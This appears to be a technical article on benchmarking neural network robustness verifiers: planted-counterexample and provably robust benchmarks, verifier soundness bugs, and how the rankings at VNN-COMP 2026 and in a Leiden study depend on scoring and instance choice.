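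Two research groups have since built benchmarks with instances whose correct answers are known. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples, so any proof that those instances are robust must be wrong. The instances in VeriStress-GT are robust by construction, so any counterexample a verifier reports for them must be wrong.

### Planting a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues use random inputs instead of real images. They draw each value of an input x₀ at random between −1 and 1 and give the input one of two labels at random. They then pick a second point x_c, in the box around x₀, that the network should misclassify. Each value of x_c differs from the corresponding value of x₀ by 98% to 100% of ε, so x_c lies close to a corner of the box. Each network gets ten inputs with a planted point and ten regular inputs without one, so that developers cannot simply assume that every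 instance has a counterexample.

Training has two conflicting aims: the network should misclassify x_c, but an attack should find no other mistake in the box and should not find x_c either. The loss is the sum of one part for each aim. If y is the correct class and t the wrong one, the first part is in effect the average, over all planted points, of

max(0, f_t's shortfall), where the shortfall is f_y(x_c) − f_t(x_c) + 0.01

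This loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The usual classification loss would keep increasing the lead, and a large lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.

The second part is adversarial training, which runs a new PGD attack on each input in every pass through the data. Ordinary adversarial training corrects the network only at the newest point the attack found. Here, correcting that point often undid corrections at older ones, so Zhou and colleagues average the loss over the points from the last 300 passes.

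Both changes were necessary. In a trial of one convolutional architecture, with four settings and five seeds per setting, ordinary adversarial training produced no hidden counterexamples, while the 300-pass window produced an average of between 5.8 and 10 out of 10. Replacing the capped loss with the usual classification loss lowered the average to between 0 and 1.2.

After training the networks for 5,000 passes, Zhou and colleagues attacked them with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They kept only the planted instances on which both failed.

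| Networks | Number | Input values | ε | Planted | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 12 | 25 or 75 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 120 | 106 |
| Convolutional with average pooling | 4 | 25 or 75 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Fully connected | 4 | 10 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 40 | 31 |
| Convolutional, tanh or sigmoid | 4 | 25 or 75 | 0.2 | 40 | 29 |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 25 or 75 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
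| Total | 26 | | | 260 | 206 |

The inputs are much smaller than a 784-pixel MNIST image, but the perturbations are large. Because the input values range from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 on the usual 0-to-1 brightness scale, or about 26 of the 255 steps.

The planted points are hard to find because the network classifies nearby points correctly. In one average-pooling network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026 away on average. A cube extending that far in every direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the box. The misclassified region may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has practically no chance of hitting it. Training has also removed the gradients that an attack would follow to reach it.

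### False proofs from three tools

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits neurons and one that splits input ranges. The table gives the number of false proofs on the three kinds of network where any occurred.

| Tool | Average pooling, of 20 | Tanh, of 18 | Vision transformer, of 20 |
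|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

The errors on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of its input with the patch's mean. The library computed bounds as if the step from one patch to the next equaled the patch width. The step was different in these networks, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

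The two tools gave the same ten wrong answers when splitting neurons, so a majority vote could have accepted them as correct. Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence of correctness if they share the code that computes the bounds.

The developers suspect a fault in how Marabou interacts with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

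A tool that passes the test may still contain a serious error. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking both ε and the limits on the neurons. A shrinkage of just over 2% excludes the planted point from the box that the tool examines, but on four convolutional networks the first false proof appeared only when the shrinkage reached between 26% and 50%. The smaller faults probably went undetected because even the shrunken problem was too hard to prove. When the team instead made the tools discard branch-and-bound cases at random, the first false proof appeared when between 38% and 45% of the cases were discarded.

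### The 2026 competition set

The α,β-CROWN team contributed a new version of SoundnessBench to VNN-COMP 2026. It has 60 instances on two ReLU networks, one plain and one residual, with an average limit of 150 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
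| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

Five tools each proved exactly 14 instances robust, and α,β-CROWN's 60 answers include 45 valid counterexamples. The set therefore probably contains 14 robust instances and 46 with counterexamples. Vibecheck found six fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN but came first because α,β-CROWN was penalised. The published totals do not show whether NeuralSAT's eight penalised answers were false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

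In the 2024 experiments, most planted counterexamples were missed by every verifier. In 2026, two tools found most of the planted counterexamples in the competition's set, either with better attacks or during branch and bound. This makes the set less useful for testing these two tools, because a tool that finds a counterexample stops before it can produce a false proof. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommend retraining the networks against new attacks as they appear.

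The organisers still relied on the tools' own counterexamples to reject a proof, rather than using the answer key for scoring. This made little difference in 2026 because α,β-CROWN found at least 45 counterexamples. A program that always answered "verified" would have lost at least 6,600 points here. Ladner and colleagues say future competitions may use known answers directly.

### Robust by construction

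In SoundnessBench, the correct answer is known only for the planted instances. A regular instance may or may not be robust, so when a tool times out on one, it may have missed a proof or there may be no proof to find. VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues released in May 2026, removes this uncertainty by using nine methods to build instances that are known to be robust.

One method computes the critical epsilon exactly, using mixed-integer programming. Suppose a ReLU has input s, which lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, and output z. The program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

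z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l(1 − a)

These conditions force z to equal s when a is 1 (the neuron is on) and to equal zero when a is 0. They therefore describe the ReLU exactly, without the extra points that the triangle relaxation would allow. For each wrong class, the solver finds the smallest change to the input that gives this class at least the score of the correct one. The size of the smallest such change across all wrong classes is the exact radius r\*, and any ε below it gives a robust instance.

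For the toy network with margin 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and x₀ = 0, the solver would find r\* = 1. An author could then set ε to 0.5, 0.9 or 0.999 times this radius. The answer remains "robust", but the smallest margin falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.001. Troxell and colleagues built 31 instances this way, on networks with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers.

Another method uses pairs of neurons of which at least one is always on. For a direction w and a positive number γ, the two inputs are

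z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀)

The two values in each pair always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. The network takes the larger ReLU output of each pair and uses the smallest of these as the score of the correct class. Every other class scores zero, so the margin is at least γ for every possible input, whatever the value of ε.

A verifier that treats the neurons separately cannot see this. With one input, x₀ = 0, w = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 1, both z₁ and z₂ range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. Interval bounds allow both to be off at once, which no input can cause. The network also needs further ReLUs to compute the maximum and minimum:

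max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

With two such pairs, interval bounds give a range of 0 to 2.2 for each pair's value and −2.2 to 2.2 for the smaller of the two. The true minimum is 0.1. The 14 instances of this type have 100 inputs and between two and 128 pairs.

The remaining methods rely on other simple arguments. In one, each convolutional block shrinks the difference between two inputs, so a perturbation has little effect on the output. In another, the first layers map the whole box to a single point, so the rest of the network can be any size.

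The label "provably robust" is too strong for one group of instances, those with networks that compute polynomials. Troxell and colleagues checked their robustness with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which, like PGD, can miss a counterexample. α,β-CROWN later proved 16 of these 22 instances robust, so the labels of the other six depend on the search alone.

### The Difficulty Profile

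Troxell and colleagues also wanted to explain why a verifier times out on one instance and not on another. Their Difficulty Profile describes each instance by five numbers, none of which requires running a complete verifier:

- **Minimum margin, M:** the lowest margin among points sampled from the box.
- **Relative interval gap, G:** (M − L)/(|M| + η), where L is the lower limit from interval bounds and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
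- **Unstable fraction, U:** the share of neurons that interval bounds cannot fix as on or off. For smooth neurons, it is the share whose slope varies by more than a set amount.
- **Local-region complexity, A:** the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients of the margin at the sampled points.
- **Effective gradient dimension, d:** the average number of input values to which the margin is effectively sensitive. For a gradient g, the formula is (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)² divided by (g₁² + g₂² + …), with η again added to the denominator.

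The toy network shows what they measure, assuming that the samples include both ends of the box:

| ε | M | L | G | U | A | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 4 | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.98 | 99 | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |

Both neurons are unstable at every ε, and the margin always has two gradients, +1 and −1, so A = ln 2. Only M and G reflect how much harder the proof gets for interval bounds as ε approaches the critical value.

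The profile can suggest why an instance in an existing benchmark is hard. The last 16 mnistfc instances have a G of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others, which suggests very loose bounds. Some synthetic instances have only one gradient region, yet tools slow down or time out on them as G grows, so loose bounds can make an instance hard even without many different regions.

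The profile has limits as an explanation. G measures how loose interval bounds are, but the leading verifiers use tighter bounds. Troxell and colleagues also tried at least 22 other measures and dropped many because they were weakly related to run times or timeouts. The five they kept may partly reflect the instances and tools in this study. Testing them on new benchmarks would show how well they predict timeouts.

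### Five verifiers on 225 robust instances

Troxell and colleagues tested the same five verifiers on 225 of these instances as they had on oval21, again without a graphics processor but with 600 seconds per instance. Because the instances are meant to be robust, a verifier fails whenever it does not prove robustness. A dash in the table means the study gives no average run time, usually because the verifier did not support the network.

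| Type of instance | Number | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons, one always on | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| ε just below the exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Worst case at a corner of the box | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired convolutional channels | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Box mapped to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
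| Shrinking perturbation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

The tools differed most on the paired-neuron instances. PyRAT proved all 14 in 21 seconds on average, while Marabou proved two. PyRAT represents sets of values in a form that preserves linear relations between neurons, which may help here, but Troxell and colleagues do not test this explanation. NeuralSAT proved fewer than half of these instances but did best when ε was close to the exact radius.

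Overall, α,β-CROWN proved 193 instances and PyRAT 160. This lead comes entirely from the attention and polynomial networks. On the 168 instances of the other six types, PyRAT proved 143, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT 142 each, and Marabou 122.

Every tool proves the same number of the 50 instances with a shrinking perturbation, but average times range from two seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT. A known answer therefore does not make an instance useful for ranking tools, and benchmark authors still have to choose the difficulty.

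### A bug that depended on the order of the classes

The 225 robust instances cannot expose a false proof, because a program that always answered "verified" would get a perfect score on them. Troxell and colleagues therefore also tested verifiers with ε set above the exact radius, where a counterexample must exist, and found a bug in a popular open-source tool. They withheld the tool's name to keep the paper anonymous for review.

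The bug affected properties with several alternatives, such as one for each wrong class. Before its main search, the tool used mixed-integer programming to check the alternatives in turn, but it returned only the result for the last one. Suppose an allowed change can switch the classification from "cat" to "dog" but not to "truck", and the tool checks "truck" last. It would find the counterexample for "dog", find none for "truck", and report the image as verified.

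A verifier should report "falsified" as soon as it finds a counterexample for any alternative, and "verified" only after ruling out all the alternatives. If it has found no counterexample but one alternative remains undecided, it must report "unknown". Reordering the classes could have hidden or exposed the error, which the developers have since corrected.

### Numerical tolerance and the 2026 rule

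On the 225 instances, tools also reported eight false counterexamples: five from Marabou, two from NeuralSAT and one from nnenum. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these to numerical tolerance. Several verifiers reported false counterexamples when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. In the toy network, the smallest margin at that ε is 0.001, so a tool that ignores differences of 0.001 would treat that margin as a tie and report a counterexample.

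The exact-radius labels are least certain close to the boundary because the mixed-integer solvers that compute the radius use floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of their constraints. If an author sets ε to 0.9999 of the computed radius, an error in that radius of slightly more than one part in ten thousand could make the label wrong. The paired-neuron instances avoid this weakness because their robustness follows from a short algebraic argument, although rounding can still affect the network when it runs.

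Tolerance can also lead organisers to accept invalid counterexamples, which is why in 2026 the competition stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the stated box. Suppose the toy instance has ε = 0.9999 and the checker allows an extra 0.001. The network is robust in the stated box, where the margin never falls below 0.0001. But the checker would also accept x = 1.0009, where the margin is −0.0009, and count the instance as falsified. The competition's real tolerances were much smaller, but the same error can happen whenever ε is close enough to the critical value.

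In 2026, the organisers also ignored any output values that a tool supplied and recomputed them with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. Ladner and colleagues describe three possible results:

| Input | Recomputed output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| within the stated limits | meets the counterexample condition exactly | correct, and refutes other tools' proofs |
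| within the stated limits | meets it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | no penalty, but does not refute other tools' proofs |
| any other case | | incorrect |

The middle category exists because two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same network, for instance by adding numbers in a different order. A point can therefore be a counterexample in a tool's own calculation but narrowly fail to be one in the organisers' calculation. The rule penalises neither that tool nor a competitor that proved the property.

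This is a sensible compromise, but it lets some wrong answers go without a penalty. Some of the paired-neuron instances have γ = 0.00001. At the original input, the correct class leads by exactly γ, which is less than the tolerance. A tool could therefore submit the unchanged input as a "counterexample" and avoid a penalty, although the network is provably robust. For the competition's checker to detect such errors, the margins must be well above 0.0001. The original SoundnessBench networks meet this requirement because their training aims for the wrong class to lead by 0.01.

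When a benchmark sets exact conditions, a counterexample that nearly meets them can also count as an error. For SAT ReLU, another 2026 benchmark with known answers, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester translated 100 random logical formulas into ReLU networks. A valid counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1. Four tools solved all 100 instances, but SuperSimple received 14 penalties. Its attack may have stopped at values such as 0.999, which break the condition by more than the tolerance, but the published totals do not include the cause.

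### From synthetic inputs to real images

Bugs found on these benchmarks are likely to affect real images too. A sound verifier must give no false proofs on any network it accepts, so one false proof on a 25-value input is enough to show that a verifier is unsound. The faulty code for average pooling would also have computed wrong bounds for photographs. Marabou 2023 gave unsound results on the competition's image-based vision transformers and also gave false proofs on 19 of the 20 planted transformer instances. If SoundnessBench had existed then, the developers could have used it to find the problem before the competition.

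An error-free result on a benchmark is weaker evidence about how a verifier handles other networks. A benchmark tests only the operations that its networks contain, and errors that depend on network size, such as accumulated rounding, may not appear in small networks. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has no transformers, and ACT did not enter it, so it provides no evidence about ACT's 200 proofs on the ViT benchmark. The two transformer networks from the original set would be a better test.

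Comparisons of speed and strength transfer least well to other benchmarks. PyRAT easily beat Marabou on the synthetic paired-neuron instances but fell far behind it on the CIFAR-10 networks in oval21. A developer relying only on the synthetic result would have chosen the weaker tool for those networks.

The Difficulty Profile helps explain why such results may not transfer. The effective gradient dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs, so it is at most 100 for the paired-neuron instances and 50 for the exact-radius ones. For seven of the hardest oval21 instances, it is above 1,000. The synthetic instances can reproduce loose bounds and unstable neurons, but not sensitivity spread over a thousand pixels.

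Zhou and colleagues defend their use of small networks by comparing their benchmark to fuzzing, in which programmers feed software artificial inputs to provoke errors. Larger networks would cause more timeouts, and a timeout provides no evidence about whether a tool is sound. This is a good argument for using small networks to find bugs, but it does not support using them to predict performance on photographs.

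The exact-radius method can combine real images with known answers. An author could take a small MNIST classifier, compute r\* for each image, and create one instance at 0.99 r\* and another at 1.01 r\*. The first is robust and the second is not, so the pair would test for both kinds of wrong answer. The method only works for networks small enough for the solver to finish, and the solver's error in r\* would have to be much less than 1%.

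For larger image classifiers, verifiers could supply proofs that a separate program can check. A false "verified" would then fail the check even if nobody knew the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, but its 2026 rules still allow a "verified" answer without a proof.

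## How the mix of instances ranks the tools: the Leiden study and VNN-COMP 2026

PyRAT beat Marabou on the paired-neuron instances and lost to it on oval21, so their overall ranking depends on how many instances of each kind a test contains and how much each instance counts. Researchers at Leiden University and the organisers of VNN-COMP chose differently on both points. They also differ on whether developers may adapt their tools to the instances beforehand.

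### Seventy-nine networks from earlier research

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They chose networks that varied in size, layer types and activation functions, all from public repositories of earlier verification research. They sampled 100 images per network and tested nine values of ε between 0.004 and 0.04, with a limit of one hour per query. The experiments used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

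The main results use a single ε of 0.012, about three of the 255 brightness steps. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, an earlier workshop paper by König, Bosman and colleagues, explains that they chose a median of the values in the literature, which ranged from 1/255 to as high as, for example, 0.05.

Five of the eight tools (BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet) ran on a single processor core. The other three, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (now part of α,β-CROWN) and BaDNB (part of the OVAL framework), used a graphics processor. All eight ran with their default settings, to show what a user would get without expert tuning. All eight can handle ReLU networks, but few can handle other kinds, so the comparison is based mainly on 25 ReLU networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which gives 2,500 instances per dataset at one ε.

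No tool was best on both datasets. Among the CPU tools, VeriNet solved the most MNIST instances and Neurify the most CIFAR-10 instances. Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN led on MNIST and BaDNB on CIFAR-10.

One likely reason is that the same ε produced very different instances on the two datasets. Together, the GPU tools solved 2,308 MNIST instances, of which 6% had counterexamples, and 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances, of which 96% did. The MNIST results therefore mostly measure how well a tool proves robustness, while the CIFAR-10 results mostly measure how well it finds counterexamples. When König and colleagues counted only proofs, MN-BaB no longer added much to the other two GPU tools on CIFAR-10, although it had solved 1,639 instances there.

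File formats and unsupported layers also affected the ranking. Neurify accepts images stored as arrays with two or four dimensions, and most of the MNIST instances it failed on came from networks that use three. BaDNB failed on 1,312 MNIST instances, all because of unsupported networks or other technical errors rather than timeouts. A low number of solved instances in this study may therefore be a poor measure of a tool's verification method.

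### Marginal contributions and Shapley values

A user can run several verifiers in parallel on each instance, as a portfolio, and stop as soon as one of them has an answer. A tool's value in the portfolio depends on how many instances it solves that the others don't.

The simplest measure is a tool's marginal contribution, which is the number of instances that no other tool in the set solves. Its weakness is that two tools that solve exactly the same instances both score zero, even if no other tool can solve any of them.

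The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this. Imagine that the tools join the portfolio one at a time, and that each gets credit for the instances it adds on joining. A tool's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders. With n tools, and s(V) for the number of instances that at least one tool in a set V solves, the value of tool v is

φ(v) = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [ s(v and the tools before it) − s(the tools before it) ]

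Suppose there are eight instances. Tool A solves numbers 1 to 6, tool B solves 1 to 5, and tool C solves 6, 7 and 8. Three tools can join in six orders:

| Joining order | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

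A quicker way to calculate this is to give each instance one point and split it equally among the tools that solve it, because each of them is equally likely to join first. Tool A gets half a point for each of its six instances, for a total of 3. Tool C gets half a point for instance 6 and a full point each for instances 7 and 8, for a total of 2.5.

Tool A solves the most instances and has the highest Shapley value, but its marginal contribution is zero because B and C together solve all eight. Tool C solves the fewest and has a marginal contribution of 2. Someone who already runs A would solve two more instances by adding C but no more by adding B.

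The same thing happened with the real tools. The table gives the results for the ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with marginal contributions and Shapley values as shares of each hardware group's total.

| Tool | MNIST solved, of 2,500 | Marginal share | Shapley share | CIFAR-10 solved, of 2,500 | Marginal share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16% | 32% | 841 | 20% | 34% |
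| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 17% | 31% | 76 | 5% | 3% |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 19% | 16% | 400 | 0% | 12% |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 25% | 14% | 915 | 75% | 42% |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 22% | 6% | 307 | 0% | 9% |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0% | 42% | 1,828 | 3% | 29% |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 69% | 39% | 1,639 | 7% | 26% |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 31% | 19% | 2,332 | 90% | 45% |

On MNIST, BaBSB solved a fifth as many instances as VeriNet but has a larger share of the total marginal contribution. Like tool A, β-CROWN solved the most instances but made almost no marginal contribution. The contrast is sharper over all nine values of ε. BaDNB solved 9,886 MNIST instances, about half of β-CROWN's 18,955, but accounts for 71% of the total marginal contribution, compared with 2% for β-CROWN.

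But percentages of a small total can mislead. At ε = 0.012, the five CPU tools together solved 1,913 MNIST instances, only 114 more than VeriNet alone. Neurify's 25% is therefore at most about 34 instances out of 2,500.

High Shapley values are also a poor guide to which tools to combine. VeriNet and nnenum have the two highest values among the CPU tools on MNIST, mostly because they solve the same large group of instances. Run side by side with half an hour each, they solved 1,817 instances, only 18 more than VeriNet solved alone in the full hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet complement each other better, and together they solved 963 of the 972 instances that at least one CPU tool solved.

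### Other values of ε and shorter time limits

A study at ε = 0.012 alone would have underrated Marabou. For small ε on MNIST, most of the other CPU tools solved far more instances, but for large ε Marabou matched or beat them. Its marginal share among these tools rises from 19% at 0.012 to 44% over all nine values. König and colleagues found that Marabou's standing improves further when only robustness proofs are counted, so it seems strongest at proving robustness where other tools time out. On CIFAR-10, the choice of ε hardly affected how the tools compared.

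The team also compared CPU and GPU tools at equal cost. They calculated from Amazon's rental prices that the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour, so they cut its time limit by that factor, to about 77 seconds. This barely reduced the GPU tools' counts. β-CROWN's MNIST count at ε = 0.012 fell from 2,247 to 2,245, and the largest drop on either dataset was 5%, for BaDNB on CIFAR-10. On these networks the tools mostly either finished quickly or did not finish at all, so a benchmark author could have used a much shorter limit and many more images.

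Even in this joint comparison, Marabou had the largest marginal share on MNIST over all nine values of ε (44%). However, the Shapley values published for the same comparison cannot be right. The value for nnenum is listed as 3%, although it solved 15,144 of 22,500 instances. With eight tools, nnenum joins first in one eighth of the possible orders, and its credit from those orders alone would exceed 8%.

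### A different answer from the 2022 competition

König and colleagues then applied the same measures to the results of VNN-COMP 2022. Some CPU tools again complemented one another, and Marabou solved several instances that β-CROWN did not. But among the GPU tools, β-CROWN was ahead almost everywhere, and the others added hardly anything.

The Leiden study attributes the difference mainly to the choice of networks, since it used 79 image classifiers for local robustness and the competition used 17. That is plausible, but competitors can also configure their tools for each benchmark and fix crashes on particular networks before the evaluation. Part of the value of BaDNB and MN-BaB in the Leiden study came from instances on which β-CROWN failed with default settings, and β-CROWN's developers might have fixed some of those failures for a competition. Testing all the tools on the 79 networks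 with tuned settings would separate the two explanations.

### How VNN-COMP 2026 converts answers into a ranking

On each benchmark, tools gained 10 points per correct answer, lost 150 per incorrect one and got nothing for a timeout or "unknown". Speed did not count within the time limit. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, and added them up across benchmarks.

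Ladner and colleagues explain that the rescaling gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. Without it, a large benchmark could dominate the ranking. The safeNLP benchmark, about sentences put to chatbots, has 1,080 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, solved 937 safeNLP instances, 46% of all the instances it solved in that track. It ranked seventh by score but would have ranked fifth by total instances solved.

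The tool teams voted on which benchmarks to include. The 24 benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams formed the regular track, and the other six formed the extended track. Teams have an obvious reason to vote for benchmarks their own tools can handle. This probably favours widely supported kinds of network, although it did not keep out the traffic-sign benchmark, on which only three tools scored. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT finished first, second and third in both tracks. In the regular track they scored 2,344.0, 2,278.6 and 1,813.6 points out of a possible 2,400.

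Weighting benchmarks equally makes the weights of individual instances very unequal. The next table shows how much one answer counted if the best tool's total is held fixed.

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved by the top-scoring tool | Value of a correct answer | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 5.6 | 83.3 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 2.8 | 41.7 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 2.6 | 39.5 |
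| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

A proof on VGGNet16 therefore counted as much as nine answers on CIFAR-100 or 60 on safeNLP. An answer also counts for more when a benchmark is hard for all the tools, because the best tool's total is then small.

A benchmark score cannot fall below zero, so errors beyond that point have no effect. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for correct answers and lost 12,900 for 86 penalised ones. The first 65 errors were enough to bring its score to zero, and the other 21 had no further effect. If it had left all 86 instances unanswered, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished third instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

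### Where the winner's lead came from

α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65.4 points. On 13 of the 24 benchmarks both tools scored 100, so the whole difference comes from the other 11. (The gaps below add up to slightly less than 65.4 because of rounding.)

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN solved | Vibecheck solved | α,β-CROWN's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 38.9 |
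| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 13.2 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 11.1 |
| ViT | 200 | 123 | 111 | 6.0 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 184 | 5.2 |
| yolo | 72 | 66 | 64 | 3.0 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 68 | 66 | 2.9 |
| malbeware | 150 | 150 | 148 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 1.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | −0.6 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 59 | 53 | −17.0 |

On five of these benchmarks, α,β-CROWN was ahead by two instances, which were worth 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.1 on VGGNet16.

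VGGNet16 classifies large photographs and has 138 million parameters, far more than most networks in the competition. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, one of Vibecheck's two developers, proposed the benchmark to test how verifiers cope with size. The perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark has only 18 instances, so the six-hour cap allows an average time limit of 20 minutes for each. Because the cap leaves room for only a few slow instances, the rescaling makes each of them count for more in the score.

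The traffic-sign benchmark had the largest effect, contributing 59% of the overall lead. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara built it from three binarised networks, in which weights or neuron outputs can only be +1 or −1. Such networks need little memory and energy, which makes them attractive for cars. For each network, they picked three images at random from a German traffic-sign dataset and paired each with five values of ε, giving 45 instances in total.

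No tool proved any of these instances robust. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, and the other tools scored nothing. The sign function that turns a neuron's value into +1 or −1 is flat except for a jump at zero, so its gradient doesn't show an ordinary PGD attack how to change the input. The benchmark therefore favors tools that can attack such networks in other ways, an ability that most of the other benchmarks hardly test.

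A different set of instances could therefore have changed the margin a great deal. α,β-CROWN would still have led by 26.5 points without the traffic signs, and by about two points without the three benchmarks on which it gained most. Its single penalised answer, on SoundnessBench, greatly reduced its lead. If it had left that instance unanswered, it would have scored 100 on that benchmark and Vibecheck 89.8, and its overall lead would have been about 93 points.

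Because of the rescaling, a third tool's result can also change the gap between two others. On ViT, ACT's 200 reported proofs counted as 100 points, so α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 and Vibecheck 55.5. Without ACT's result, they would have scored 100 and 90.2, widening the gap between them from 6.0 to 9.8 points with no change in their own answers.

### Which leads are larger than chance

One tool's lead over another matters to a user only if it would probably hold on new instances of the same kind. Because all tools run on the same instances, a sign test can compare two of them using only the instances that exactly one of them solved. If the tools were equally good, each of these instances would be equally likely to be solved by either tool. The test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur by chance.

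The run times that Ladner and colleagues list for each instance make this possible for CIFAR-100 and Challenging Certified Training. α,β-CROWN solved every instance of VGGNet16, malbeware and nn4sys, so Vibecheck cannot have solved any that α,β-CROWN missed.

| Benchmark | Only α,β-CROWN solved | Only Vibecheck solved | p-value | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 11.1 |
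| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| malbeware | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 6 | 1 | 0.13 | 13.2 |
| nn4sys | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 5.2 |

Only the lead on nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, is clearly larger than chance would explain. That lead was worth less than half as many points as the one on VGGNet16, which is based on two instances. A tool needs at least six wins and no losses for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

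The paired test can also detect a small lead that comparing totals would miss. Suppose one tool solves 160 of 200 instances and another solves 154. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference of six is smaller than its sampling error. But if the first tool solved every instance the second did and six more, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.03.

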